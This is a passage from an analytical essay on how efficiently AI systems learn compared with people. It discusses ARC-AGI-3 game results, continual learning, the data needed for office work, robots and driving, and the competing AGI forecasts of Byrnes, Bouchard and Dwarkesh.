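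These results are strong evidence against the claim that neural networks cannot learn new things from little experience, but they have limits. The score counts actions but not thinking, so a model may reason through many possible moves before making one. Byrnes's complaint about AlphaZero, that imagined games are still part of how it learns, applies here too. The thinking is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's runs with the adapted setup cost about $17,000 to $23,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Developers are also free to train models on similar games, which Chollet's formula would count as experience.

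The games are also much tidier than ordinary life. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and it has not called GPT-6 Astra one. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model appears to be a genuine advance but expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

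Marcus also feels vindicated by how the model played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan, which is close to the symbolic world model he has long recommended. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote one program to find a route through a maze with guards, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The model made these specialised subsystems itself while learning a single game, so they are evidence that a general learner can produce specialised parts when a task requires them. They do not show that an engineer has to design such parts in advance.

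### Where slow learning is still a problem

Models learn these games so quickly that it is surprising companies still buy so many examples for office work. According to Dwarkesh, the firms that supply expert data earn billions of dollars a year and recruit people such as lawyers, who write realistic merger documents, and consultants, who write market research. A likely explanation is that a game responds to every move, so a model can discover the rules by experiment, whereas the faults in a contract may not be discovered until years later. A contract's quality also depends on conventions and judgements that are not written in it.

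The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and Dwarkesh sees this as another sign that AI progress depends on data. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they cannot see its training methods from those answers, so he infers that the answers matter more. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or move between companies.

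For some kinds of work, little data is available at any price. The writer Yarrow Bouchard cites private business negotiations, factory equipment that almost nobody has filmed, and psychotherapy, where privacy prevents recording. A person can learn these jobs by watching a colleague and then practising. A machine that needs a thousand times as many examples cannot learn them in the usual way, although a model that learns well from its prompt might need far fewer.

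Robots pose a similar problem. Dwarkesh points out that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm can already do much more useful work than current AI can get out of it. This suggests that the main obstacle is learning rather than machinery. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but he says this is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. The operator starts with decades of experience using hands, but if a machine needs an equivalent foundation, somebody still has to find a way to give it one.

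### Learning on the job

An AI system that does a job for a year also needs to get better at it, as a new employee would. Researchers call this continual learning, and current models mostly have to do it through their prompts and notes.

Even so, models improved at learning from practice during 2026. Three systems were the first to get substantially better at a board game over ten playthroughs, and Ou found that they improved almost as much as people did. Frieder's agent shows how much good notes can help, because it can still read the notes in its files after the original record no longer fits in the prompt.

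However, ten playthroughs are very little practice, and some kinds of knowledge cannot be captured in notes. An experienced dentist could not describe how much pressure to use precisely enough to make a beginner equally good. A system also has to search its notes, and when there are many, it may miss an old one that is relevant. Storing lessons in the model's parameters would avoid both problems, but none of these results show a model doing this reliably over months of varied work without losing older skills.

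Companies can partly make up for this by training new versions often. ARC Prize lists results for GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. If a company can train on data from its models' work, a lesson from one office could reach every copy within weeks, which no human profession can match. But frequent releases help less with knowledge that matters to only one customer, or that the customer wants to keep private.

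The weakness of a fixed system is easy to see in competition. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in the strategy game *StarCraft II* in 2019 and beat professionals in short matches. Bouchard argues that a professional would win a series of a hundred games spread over a month, because the human would discover the program's habits while the program stayed the same. This is a thought experiment, but some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped improving because it kept meeting the same few hundred opponents, who had learned how to beat it. Today's language models could adapt somewhat by taking notes between games.

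### Twenty hours of driving lessons

Driving is the most popular example of the data gap. Dwarkesh says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its driving software.

Besides those 20 hours, a 16-year-old has been awake for about 85,000 hours, learning how things move and what other people are likely to do. The table converts the companies' miles into hours at the same average speed.

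| | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 80 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,900 times |

Dwarkesh estimates that the companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. Tesla's mileage fits that estimate, but Waymo's fits only if we also count its billions of simulated miles. Each billion adds about 390 times as much data as the teenager's 16 years.

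Mileage also overstates how much data the software needed to learn. Many of the miles were routine, and the companies kept driving after their systems had become competent. They also need miles to prove that the cars are safe. In the United States someone dies in a crash roughly once every 80 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate than average. A teenager gets a licence without comparable evidence, and new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones.

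The small size of a car's computer may explain more of the difference. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 20 or 30 hours of lessons with all of a company's data. But he rejects the idea that size or running cost stops today's algorithms from learning to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of a childhood.

One of his critics sees a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that plans with a learned world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tested this. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, so even this system would need nearly 900 times as much practice as a teenager. But a machine can learn to drive inefficiently and still do the job, as Waymo shows by carrying passengers without a driver in several cities. Waymo's system took many years of work, and it can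 only drive.

### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Byrnes and Bouchard both think that current AI lacks something fundamental that people have. Byrnes concludes that a much better algorithm remains to be found, and that AGI could then need very little hardware. Bouchard emphasises that nobody knows what the missing ingredient is, and in late 2025 put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. As Byrnes has pointed out, these views are more compatible than they sound. The efficiency of human learning shows that such an algorithm is possible, but gives almost no information about when anyone will find it.

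Bouchard's forecast therefore needs further arguments, and some of those offered have not held up. One was that language models, despite being trained on nearly everything written, had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted that. Another was that AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional player, based on 60,000 years of simulated play and a deliberately generous 23 years for the human. A later estimate from AlphaStar's published training settings gives about 13,300 years, which would reduce the ratio to about 580. The gap is very large either way, but AlphaStar had to learn almost everything from *StarCraft* itself, while a trained language model starts a new game with a great deal of knowledge from its training.

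Bouchard also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that increasing reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious objection to growth by computation alone, but it depends on the methods staying as inefficient as they were. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 81% in eight months with far less electricity than that.

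Dwarkesh expects the gap in learning efficiency to matter mainly in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, such as software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will make them more useful. Others reply that even if models always needed a hundred times as much data as people, this would not prevent rapid automation, because running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary.

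According to Dwarkesh, the AI companies plan to deal with the remaining jobs by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers make learning more sample-efficient. He leaves open whether inefficient learners could do this. Progress on this problem is easy to check, as it is in mathematics, where that has helped machines. A researcher can train a small network on 100 million words, measure its error on new text and know the same day whether a change has helped. But small experiments can mislead, because some improvements work only at large scale and others disappear there. Testing the best ideas on large models would still take a lot of time and computation.
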